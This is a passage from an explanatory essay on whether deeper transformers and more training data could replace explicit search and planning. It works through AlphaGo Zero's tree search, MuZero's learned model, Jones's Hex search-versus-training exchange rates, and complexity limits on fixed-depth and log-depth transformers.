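# Can deeper neural networks and more data replace explicit search and planning?

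## The proposal and the terms it uses

Planning, in computer science, means choosing an action by working out what would follow from it. For decades programmers wrote planners by hand. Such a program lists the available moves, computes the position each one leads to, lists the replies, and compares the positions at the end of each sequence. A neural network instead uses a long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn numbers describing a problem into numbers describing an answer. The settings of those operations, called weights, come from training on examples. In 2016 the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with AlphaGo, a program that combined the two approaches. A neural network suggested and judged moves inside a search program that engineers had written.

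One proposal for going beyond AlphaGo is to drop the search program and let the network do everything. It consists of three claims. The layers claim is that enough layers, the successive stages of a network's computation, would supply all the computation that planning needs. Stated loosely, each new layer gives the network more subspaces to reason in. The data claim is that enough training data would teach the network to repeat the necessary step, either in successive layers or by running the same layers again. The planning claim is that the resulting network would plan over problem statements and goals as AlphaGo plans over board positions.

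AlphaGo gives the idea some support. Go offers 361 opening moves and a full game can run to 300 moves, so a naive count of the possible games comes to about 361³⁰⁰. In the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Eric Jang (2026) said he had always found it "very mysterious" how a ten-layer network could replace simulating so deep into the tree of moves. If ten layers can replace that much search, a few hundred might replace the rest, though that depends on what each layer contributes.

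### What a layer does

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper from Anthropic by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, explains how the parts of a transformer fit together by analyzing very small ones.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The length of that list is the network's width. Every layer then computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them. If x₀ is the starting vector at one position and Fₙ stands for everything layer n computes, then

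xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

(Fₙ also depends on the vectors at other positions, which the formula leaves out.) The vector after any layer is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is the residual stream. It does no processing itself, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because a layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to the stream. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run of this computation from input to scores, and in a language model it yields one token. Depth is the number of layers applied in sequence during a forward pass. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

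Inside a layer there are two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For the position i, a head computes

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is how much attention position i pays to position j, the matrix W_V picks out what to take from there, and W_O determines where in the vector at position i the result goes. The second part, a small network called an MLP, then works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues count attention and MLP as two layers; here one layer means the pair.

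Both parts "read" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which picks out certain directions and ignores the others, and both "write" by adding a vector back. A subspace is a set of directions that carries one kind of information. Suppose the stream had only six numbers and the network had to find its way out of a maze. The first two numbers might hold the present square, the next two the exit, and the last two nothing yet. A layer could read the first four, work out which way the exit lies, and add the answer into the last pair, where a later layer would find it. Each pair is then a subspace. (In a real network the directions need not line up with single entries in the list. Rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, and the network behaves exactly as before.)

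Real streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head typically works in 64 or 128, so many heads can operate without interfering with one another. A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. *Talking Heads* (2024) found evidence for such channels in two language models trained on ordinary text too. It traced a mechanism the models use to suppress selected items from their context, and found that early layers write features into small subspaces that later layers read.

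### Why extra layers do not bring extra subspaces

On this picture, the number of separate subspaces depends on the network's width, so the loose wording of the layers claim is wrong. A stream of 4,096 numbers has room for 64 non-overlapping subspaces of 64 dimensions each, whether the network has ten layers or a thousand, because each new layer reads and writes the same vector as the layers before it.

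If anything, adding layers makes the crowding worse. An MLP usually has about four times as many internal units, or neurons, as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and their outputs must pass through the stream to reach an equally large number of neurons above.

The figure of 64 counts subspaces at exact right angles, but networks can also use directions that are not perpendicular. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, yet *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed small networks arranging five features as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a signal of strength 1 along one also registers at about 0.31 along the next. Wider vectors have far more directions at nearly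 right angles, and the interference between any two can be small. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says that a layer of dimension n may therefore represent many more than n features. Computing with these features is harder than storing them, because the nonlinear operations inside a layer add considerably more interference, in ways that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) says are not fully understood. Width therefore sets a soft limit on how much the stream can hold at once, and adding depth does not raise it.

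Depth lets a model use one result in computing the next. Elhage and colleagues show this with transformers that have attention heads and no MLPs. With a single layer of heads, such a model amounts to a large set of lookup tables, of the form "if this word came earlier and the present word is that one, raise the odds of this third word". This causes odd mistakes, because a head that raises the odds of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the odds of "keep … in bay". A model with two layers can also form what they call an induction head. A head in the first layer records, at each position, which token came just before it. A head in the second layer uses that record to find where the present token last occurred, and copies whatever followed it. The model can then continue a pattern that has appeared only once in the text it is given. Putting the same heads side by side in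 one layer would only have added more tables, because the second head needs the first head's output as input.

These were toy models, and the experiment does not show how much the ninetieth layer of a large model contributes. An essay from April 2026, *The Second Half of Model Architecture*, argues that many layers in deep networks learn to contribute little or nothing, leaving the network "nominally deep but effectively shallow". The essay also promotes a different way of connecting layers, so its diagnosis is partly promotional, but it identifies a real gap between the depth a network has and the depth it uses.

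Stated more carefully, the layers claim is that if the stream is wide enough to hold the intermediate results, each added layer lets a forward pass carry a computation one dependent step further, and with enough layers it could go as far as planning requires. This is weaker than the loose version because it assumes sufficient width, and each layer provides only the opportunity for another step. The proposal also needs the data claim because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so training has to produce the same step forty times for a procedure that repeats it across forty layers. If one block of layers ran in a loop, training would have to produce the step only once.

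### Searching a maze and remembering it

A maze with five forks in a row, each offering left or right, has 32 routes. If only one leads out, a short program can find it by following the routes one by one, backing up whenever it meets a wall, and then report that route's first turn. This is explicit search, in which a program outside the network generates options, follows their consequences and compares them.

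Now suppose someone runs that program on a hundred thousand mazes, records the right first turn for each, and trains a network on the pairs. Given a new maze, the network outputs "left" in one forward pass. If it does so by recognising the type of maze, without following any route, then the search took place earlier, when the program solved the training mazes, and the network has only learned from the results. This is called amortisation, a term borrowed from the practice of spreading a large cost over many uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) defines it as using learning to predict the solutions to similar problems that recur, and reports that it can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one afresh.

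Amortisation saves computation once the number of mazes exceeds T / (S − f), where S is the computation needed for one search, f is that for one forward pass, and T is the total for producing the examples and training the network. With made-up figures of 1,000 for S, 10 for f and a million for T, this happens after about 1,010 mazes. The saving also depends on the new mazes resembling the old ones, because the network's speed comes from what the problems have in common.

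Developers of language models face a similar choice. If they have a model that scores answers, they can generate many answers to each question and keep the best, which is a simple form of explicit search. Or they can train the language model against the scores until its first answer is usually good. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the company Conjecture, separates working out an answer on the spot from learning a mapping to answers. A commenter on the post used these two methods to illustrate the difference.

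The proposal depends on a third way to get out of the maze, in which the network might work through the routes itself. Its first layer could mark every square one step from the start, the next layer every square two steps away, and so on until the marks reach the exit. Later layers could then trace the route back to its first turn. This would be learned search, which does the same job as the program but is learned in training instead of written by a person. A language model could also search in text, by writing "left, then right, dead end, go back" before it answers. Such text is called a chain of thought, and it spreads the work over many forward passes. If an outside program draws a hundred such attempts and picks one, that program is doing explicit search, however good the attempts are.

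On familiar mazes, a network that relies on memory and a network that searches give the same answer, so a good score does not show which kind of network produced it. Readers of *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* discussed this problem. One argued that because language models imitate goal-seeking people so well, something close to search must be happening inside the forward pass. Another replied that training on such a scale could produce rules of thumb that look goal-directed without any search. The reply seems right as far as it goes, so the evidence has to come from testing the network on mazes longer than any in training, testing it on mazes with one wall moved so that the usual turn fails, or looking inside it for signs of search.

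### Representing, discovering and affording a procedure

The proposal raises three questions, and even a complete account of how a network could search would answer only one of them.

Whether a network can represent a procedure is a mathematical question. Someone can settle it by choosing weights by hand that make the network mark the maze square by square, or by proving that no weights would do so in a network of that size. Whether training finds those weights is an empirical question, and training can fail to find them even when they exist. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error on the examples. If the exit in the training mazes is usually to the north-east, learning to head north-east reduces the error quickly, and after that there may be little error left for a better method to reduce. How much computation the network uses is a separate question. A forward pass of fixed depth uses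 the same amount on an easy maze as on a hard one of the same size, whereas a search program can stop when it finds the exit, so a network might learn to search perfectly and still be computationally inefficient.

Byrnes (2020), in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, separated three questions about imitating Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used. He wrote that a network that feeds its output back into itself could imitate the search in principle, but that whether training would get it to do so was "a big 'if'". He also guessed, with low confidence, that the imitation might be a million times less efficient. By 2023 he was warning readers not to take that guess as his current view.

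With the questions separated, one can say what would count for and against each claim.

| Claim | It holds if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Adding layers at a sufficient width lets one forward pass complete plans with more dependent steps | Useful plans need more steps than any practical depth provides |
| Data | Trained networks apply the same step again at successive layers or loops, and keep doing so on problems longer than those in training | More data mainly improves recall of familiar cases, and accuracy collapses beyond them |
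| Planning | A network with no outside search program handles unfamiliar problems stated in words as well as one that has such help, at a comparable cost | Outside search keeps adding accuracy that no affordable amount of depth or data makes up for |

The planning claim does not follow from the other two. Go has a complete list of legal moves, each move has one exact result, and a simple count at the end decides who won. A network that learned to search by playing Go would have learned under those conditions. In theorem proving, someone can check the finished proof, but nobody can give the network a short list of useful next steps. Making a hospital run better has no fixed list of moves and no agreed final score, so a planner would have to supply both before it could search.

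## What search adds to the network in AlphaGo

Go gives unusually clear figures for what search contributes, because DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero both with search and without it. AlphaGo Zero was a successor to the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind trained the program only on games it played against itself.

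AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position s and returns (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ is the network's weights. The policy p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value v estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a certain win for the player to move. The earlier AlphaGo had separate networks for p and v, and it also evaluated positions by playing them out to the end with quick, crude moves. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, so its search uses only the network to evaluate unfinished positions.

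### One simulation, step by step

The search method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), grows a tree of possible futures. The present position is the root and each branch is a move. For every move a from a position s, the program stores three numbers: N(s,a), how many simulations have gone through that move; P(s,a), the probability the network gave it; and Q(s,a), the average value of the positions those simulations reached. One simulation goes like this:

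1. Select. Starting at the root, the program picks a move with the formula below, goes to the position it leads to, and repeats this until it comes to a position it has not yet examined.
2. Expand. It adds a branch for every legal move from that position, each with N = 0.
3. Evaluate. It runs the network once on the position. The probabilities in p become the P of the new branches, and v becomes the estimate for the position.
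4. Back up. It retraces its path to the root, adding 1 to each N on the way and averaging v into each Q. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of v flips from one level to the next.

In the select step, the program takes the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Σ_b N(s,b) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c_puct is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Q favors moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move increases the denominator of U, so the bonus shrinks as evidence about the move accumulates.

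Suppose there are three candidate moves, c_puct is 1, and 100 simulations have already passed through this position. The square root is then 10, and for move A the bonus is 0.60 × 10 / 80 = 0.075. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

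The program follows B, although A has the better average and twice the probability. The network then evaluates the position at the end of that line. If the value is −0.75 for the player choosing here, B's average drops from 0.05 to 0.01, its score drops to about 0.154, and the next simulation goes to A. If the value is 0.65, B's average rises to 0.08 and the next simulation explores B again.

In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move according to the visit counts, with probabilities

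π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the program varies its moves. At τ = 1 it plays each move with probability proportional to its visit count, and as τ approaches 0 it always plays the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, since a high average might come from only two lucky simulations.

The search uses the same network that could have picked a move directly. It improves on that choice by applying the network to later positions, where a threatened capture has already succeeded or failed, and using those evaluations to choose the current move. This should matter for ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training. That fits the idea that a network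 has trouble following long forced sequences in one forward pass, but doesn't establish it.

### Training the network to imitate the search

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and then went round a cycle. The program played against itself, running a full search before every move. For each position s it stored the search's probabilities π and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

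l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The third term discourages large weights, and its c is a small constant unrelated to c_puct.

In the invented position, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose the full search ends with 400, 1,120 and 80 visits, which makes π 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The middle term of the loss is then 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network output exactly π. Once training has moved the network in that direction, the next search from a similar position starts out favouring B. It can spend its simulations on the moves after B, because the network already favours the move that the previous search had to find. The values improve too, since the results z come from games played at the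 strength of the search.

In the first run the cycle lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. A new network was used for self-play only if it beat the current one in more than 55% of 400 games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

This loop is amortisation, and Silver and colleagues describe the training step similarly, as projecting the search policy back into the network. In the maze example, though, the search program stayed the same. So did the tree search in an earlier Atari project by Guo and colleagues, which did not use the network trained on its output. AlphaGo Zero uses the trained network in its search, so each round of amortisation improves the search that produces the next round's examples.

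According to the introduction to the Eric Jang interview, MCTS also gives the network a better move to imitate at every turn, whereas a program that learns only from wins and losses has to work out which of its many moves deserved the credit. The introduction's phrase "strictly better" is a little too strong, since Silver and colleagues say only that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network alone.

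DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54% accuracy against 49% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. This result is a problem for the claim that more data can make search unnecessary, because search produced the self-taught network's training data. Removing search from training as well as from play would require another source of moves better than the network's own.

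### Switching the search off

A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. Silver and colleagues then entered the trained network in a tournament both with search, at five seconds per move, and as a raw network that played its most probable move. The version with search reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the raw network reached 3,055.

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. If the weaker player is d points behind, its expected score per game is

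E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

For a gap of 2,130 points, this comes to about 0.0000047, or one win in roughly 211,000 games. (The manuscript prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would give about one win in 200, but it also equates a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning, which is consistent only with 10.) The figure is extrapolated from results against players of intermediate strength, so it is best read as "practically never".

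The raw network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, was rated 3,144, so the raw network's expected score against it was about 37%. The raw network was better trained and nearly matched AlphaGo Fan with a single forward pass, whereas AlphaGo Fan used two networks, a tree search and 176 graphics processors. Against the version that beat Lee Sedol, rated 3,739, the raw network's expected score was only about 2%.

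So amortisation had captured much of the benefit of search, but a very large gap remained. Part of that gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The network had learned to imitate searches of 1,600 simulations, but five seconds allow about 20,000 at the speed of the training searches, and perhaps half that with the larger network.

The network may also have been too small. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained similar programs on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, and worked out which network size gives the best play for a given amount of training compute. If their formula carries over to Go, DeepMind could have got a better rating from the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger. They caution that it may not, since Go is a far bigger game with different mechanics. They also note that a smaller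 network runs faster, which is useful when each move has a time limit, especially for a program that runs its network thousands of times per move. Someone who planned to do without search would have designed a different network, as researchers have since done for chess, so the 2,130-point gap is specific to this network.

### How much training replaces how much search

A more useful experiment would vary training and search separately to measure how much of one makes up for the other. Jones (2021) did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a generalised form of AlphaGo Zero. He could rate his players against perfect play because the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

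Jones trained all his networks using searches of 64 nodes, where a node is one position in the tree. He then had finished 9×9 networks play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which later analysed the resulting curves, points out that the differences between points on a curve therefore come entirely from the search at play time. Larger searches made every network stronger until its performance levelled off. Jones found that with ten times the training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth of the play-time compute to be just as strong. This held down to a single node, which is effectively no search.

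At that rate, cutting the search by a factor of k takes about k^0.85 times as much training. Eliminating a 64-node search takes about 34 times as much. For AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations, the factor would be about 530, which would extend the 40-day training run to about 58 years on the same hardware. The Go estimate is only an illustration, since Jones did not test Go. It also assumes that the network stays the same size. A larger network needs more compute per forward pass, which offsets part of the saving from reducing search.

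Jones was surprised that training and search trade at nearly equal factors. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all possible positions. The factors also apply to very different amounts of computation. A 64-node search with one of his smaller networks takes about 260 million arithmetic operations, and his largest training runs took about 10¹⁷. Increasing training from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations to cut that search by fourteen fifteenths would reduce total computation only after some 370 million moves. The extra training might be worthwhile for a program that plays constantly, but it would not be for one that plays a few thousand games.

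Jones's result does support the proposal in one respect. On a small board, enough training can fully make up for the lack of search during play. But Jones's networks all learned from 64-node searches, so more training also meant more search before the match. He didn't test a network that did without search in both training and play, so his result doesn't show that search is dispensable altogether.

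It is also unclear how far the rate extends. In Hex on a 9×9 board, Jones reached perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card, with a network of only 500,000 weights. Once a network plays perfectly, search cannot improve its play. Random and perfect play on that board are about 2,000 Elo apart, slightly less than the gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without its search. Perfect play in Go is not known to be within reach, so a better-trained network may simply become a better guide for a search that is still worth running.

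Language models show similar exchange rates between training compute and compute at the time of use, which goes mostly to generating text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on difficult science questions. To match a model trained with ten times as much compute, one model needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million versus 111,300). The report adds that the exchange has limits, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives its rule of thumb only for "the current margins". Rates measured with moderate amounts of both training and search are weak evidence about what happens when either is removed.

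### What the search needs from outside

Besides a network, AlphaGo Zero's search needs four things that the programmers provided.

Search needs a state, which is a description of the current situation that includes everything important. In Go, the stones on the board are not enough. The rules forbid repeating earlier positions, so the network receives the last eight positions, along with whose turn it is. Search also needs the legal moves in every position it reaches and a simulator that gives the exact position after any move, because a stone misplaced at move three would invalidate the rest of a forty-move search. Finally, it needs a final score, so that the winner doesn't depend on the network's own estimate.

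Scoring a finished game took some care even in Go. Human players stop when they both consider the game finished, agree on which stones are dead, and play on if they disagree. A program can't rely on such agreement millions of times a day. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final position a definite score, and used Chinese rules for tournament games. Language models face a harder version of each of the four, which is partly why MCTS has been difficult to apply to them.

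Silver and colleagues also built in some facts, such as that a rotated Go board is equivalent to the original. These facts made learning easier, but a search could run without them.

### MuZero learned the simulator and kept the search

Two years later DeepMind tried to do without the simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, which searches in much the same way but has to learn for itself what its moves lead to. It consists of three learned functions:

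s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The first, h, turns what the program has observed so far (board positions or video game frames) into a list of numbers s⁰, the hidden state. The second, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move a^k and returns the next hidden state, along with any points r^k the move would earn. The third, f, gives a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a board. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies g three times in a row. MCTS still decides which moves to try, stores the visit counts and averages the values, but the nodes of its tree are now hidden states.

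Training unrolls g for five steps along games the program has played and penalises errors in the predicted policy, value and reward. It doesn't require the hidden state to resemble a board, so the state can leave out whatever doesn't help with those predictions.

| The search needs | AlphaGo Zero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Recent board positions | A hidden state computed by h |
| Available moves | Legal moves from the rules, throughout the tree | Legal moves from the game at the root only; deeper down, the learned policy |
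| A simulator | The rules of Go | The learned function g |
| A final score | The rules, in training and inside the search | Real results in training; learned estimates inside the search |

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record on 57 Atari games without being given their rules. A network can evidently learn a usable simulator from experience. However, the results still had to come from real games, and people still had to write the search program.

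How much search added depended on the game. In Go, MuZero kept improving when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, the benefit was much smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which is equivalent to following the raw policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". If so, training had built nearly all of those benefits into the policy in Atari, but had left much for search to add in Go. They attribute the difference to Go's need for precise planning, and perhaps to a less accurate learned model in Atari.

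Search also helped in training, even in games where it added little during play. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) distinguishes two uses of search in MuZero, selecting actions and generating the targets from which the policy learns. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search-based training with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from rewards without looking ahead through a tree. The same network then learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This was one game and one alternative method, but the result agrees with the evidence from Hex, where the networks that could play without search had all learned from search.

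*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model evaluates ways of playing less accurately the further they depart from its training games, a weakness that an exact simulator does not have. Without the learned policy to guide it, a search using this model could not plan effectively. On this account, the policy saves time and also keeps the search among moves for which the model is reliable. That would explain how MuZero could benefit from long searches in Go, where its policy was already excellent. The finding is less encouraging for unfamiliar problems, in which the best plan may begin with a move to which the policy assigns a low probability.

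MuZero comes closer to the proposal than AlphaGo Zero because g is a learned step that the system applies repeatedly to its own output. But g only computes the result of each move it is given. The surrounding program chooses which line of play to extend, stores the alternatives separately, and uses the results to evaluate the first move. A network that planned without such a program would also have to do this work within its layers.

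## How much searching a fixed number of layers can do

MuZero's search program can call its learned simulator as often as it needs to, but a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers. We can use complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the input, to partly work out how much searching those layers could do with the best possible weights. The theory deals only with what a network could represent.

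### What constant depth rules out

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits built from threshold gates. A threshold gate tests whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its input bits are 1. Given 110011, a gate that tests whether at most three bits are 1 outputs 0, because there are four. Gates feed into other gates, and the longest chain from input to output is the circuit's depth. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at every input length n with constant depth and a polynomial number of gates, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Since gates can work in parallel, a circuit with constant depth takes the same number of steps however long the input is.

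Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, this is because an attention head adds up contributions from all positions at once. Threshold gates can reproduce that sum in a few rounds, so they can reproduce a fixed number of layers in a fixed number of rounds. The proof assumes that the network's numbers are only about log n bits long for an input of n tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than is practical, so more exact arithmetic would not remove the limit.

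Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that an ordinary program solves quickly by working step by step. Examples include solving a system of linear equations exactly and checking a set of if-then rules for contradictions, where each conclusion can trigger the next rule. If the belief is right, any given transformer will get some instances of these problems wrong once the input is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal's list also includes planning in its textbook form, in which the input describes the possible actions and a goal, and the question is whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. This problem is provably outside TC⁰, but it is so hard in general that ordinary programs probably can't solve it in a reasonable time either.

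These results apply to sufficiently large inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on small inputs, and their proof doesn't give a threshold. They also speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. That would be a problem for the proposal, because processing every position at once lets developers train transformers on so much data but also restricts what the layers can do in sequence.

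### Doubling the known distance

Three years later, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length n. The logarithm is to base 2, so it counts the doublings needed to get from 1 to n, which is 4 for n = 16 and only 10 for n = 1,024. One of the two main problems they studied was reachability, which means deciding whether a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) contains a path from one given node to another. A maze is a graph whose nodes are squares, so deciding whether it has a way through is a reachability problem.

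A network is given 16 nodes in a row, each joined to the next, and has to determine whether node 1 is connected to node 16. The simplest method moves one step per layer, like the earlier network that marks the squares of a maze. The first layer establishes that node 1 reaches node 2, the second that it reaches node 3, and the fifteenth that it reaches node 16.

The other method works on all pairs of nodes at once. Let B_r(i, j) mean that the network knows, after round r, of a path from i to j. The rules are:

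B₀(i, j) holds if i = j or an edge leads from i to j

C_(r+1)(i, k, j) holds if B_r(i, k) and B_r(k, j) both hold

B_(r+1)(i, j) holds if C_(r+1)(i, k, j) holds for at least one k

So C checks whether two known paths meet at a midpoint k, and B records whether any such midpoint exists. Each round doubles the maximum path length the network can recognise.

| Round | Longest path covered | Farthest node known from node 1 | Midpoint used |
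|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 edge | 2 | none |
| 1 | 2 edges | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 edges | 16 | 9 |

In the last round, the network joins the path from 1 to 9 to the path from 9 to 16. It already has the second path because it has been working on every pair of nodes, including pairs a search from node 1 would not have reached yet. For a row of 1,024 nodes, doubling takes 10 rounds and the step-by-step method takes 1,023.

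In Merrill and Sabharwal's design, each round uses two layers, one for C and one for B. Another 18 layers handle bookkeeping, such as working out which pair of nodes each position in the text stands for. The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 16 nodes the total is 26, which is more than 15 and so saves nothing. For 128 nodes it is 32, about the depth of a small language model, and 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion nodes.

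Those figures count only depth. The network also needs a text position for every pair of nodes and another for every triple (i, k, j), which makes n² + n³ positions for n nodes. That is 4,352 positions for 16 nodes, about 2.1 million for 128 nodes, and a 28-digit number for 2.1 billion nodes. A short program that follows edges from node 1 would answer the 16-node question after looking at 15 edges, whereas the network checks 4,096 triples in each of four rounds. Doubling saves time by doing far more work in parallel. The design also needs some attention heads that can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, which standard language models don't have.

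Even so, the result supports the layers claim. Under the usual conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for reachability on graphs of every size, but a modest depth is enough for any graph size likely to come up in a prompt. Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth network stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input. A logarithmic number of written reasoning steps does not take it beyond TC⁰ either.

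Merrill and Sabharwal also ran an experiment on a related task, tracking shuffles. The input is a list of shuffles of five objects, and at each position the network has to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. Doubling works here too, since a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. They proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n shuffles. They trained ordinary transformers, with separate weights in each layer, on 100 million sequences, and recorded the longest stretch over which each network stayed at least 95% accurate.

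The networks needed about 4.8 more layers each time the length doubled, close to the 4 in the proof. On the fitted line, going from 6 layers to 24 extends the reliable length from about 23 shuffles to about 310. Making a 6-layer network eight times wider, from 128 to 1,024, extends it only from about 9 to about 30. If the width trend continued far past the widths tested, a 6-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the 24-layer one. The results come from the best of several training runs at each size, so they show what training can achieve on this task, not what it usually achieves. They also cover only shuffles, and experiments on whether networks learn to search graphs have had more mixed results.

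### Searches that do not split in half

Doubling works for reachability because the two halves of a path are independent. Whether node 9 leads to node 16 doesn't depend on how the path reached node 9, so the network can work out both halves at the same time and then join them. Shuffles have the same property. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the method extends to any operation where it makes no difference which neighbouring items are combined first, provided a few layers can combine two of them.

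The method also needs a manageable number of possible midpoints. The example had 16, all listed in the input. The input to a Go program describes a single position, and the program has to generate the others. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, of which more than 10¹⁷⁰ are legal. A table of which positions lead to which others would be far too large to build. In planning, a short description of the actions usually generates an enormous graph, and doubling on that graph would need a similarly enormous network.

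An opponent creates a further difficulty. One good route is enough to solve a maze, but a Go position is won only if the player has at least one move that still wins after every possible reply. "At least one" acts as an OR gate and "every" as an AND gate, so even if someone wrote out all the positions of a small game, finding the winner would mean evaluating a logic circuit with one gate per position. An ordinary program does this easily by starting from the finished games and working backwards. But circuit evaluation is also on Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems that logarithmic depth cannot handle, unless NC = P, which would mean that every problem ordinary programs can solve quickly also has a very fast parallel solution. Few researchers expect that to be true. Nobody has found a general way to do the second half of such a calculation before finishing the first.

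Monte Carlo tree search is sequential in another way, because each simulation picks its route using the visit counts and averages from earlier simulations. If evaluating one position took ten layers, 1,600 simulations run one after another would take 16,000 layers, while GPT-3 has 96. Real programs evaluate some positions in batches, which lowers this number somewhat. A network also doesn't need to copy the program this literally. It could follow many lines in parallel for a few moves each, then rely on learned judgement. But this would be a different, shallower search, and only testing could show how well the network plays.

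### Perfect play on boards of every size

People sometimes mistake another limit, on playing Go or chess perfectly, for an argument for explicit search. Complexity theory applies to a board game only if the board can grow, because a game on a fixed board has finitely many positions and an enormous table could in principle hold the right move for each. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, a reference page that collects such results, notes that ordinary chess is finite but chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, as Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved. Wolfe, in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, credits Robson with the same result for Go under Japanese rules.

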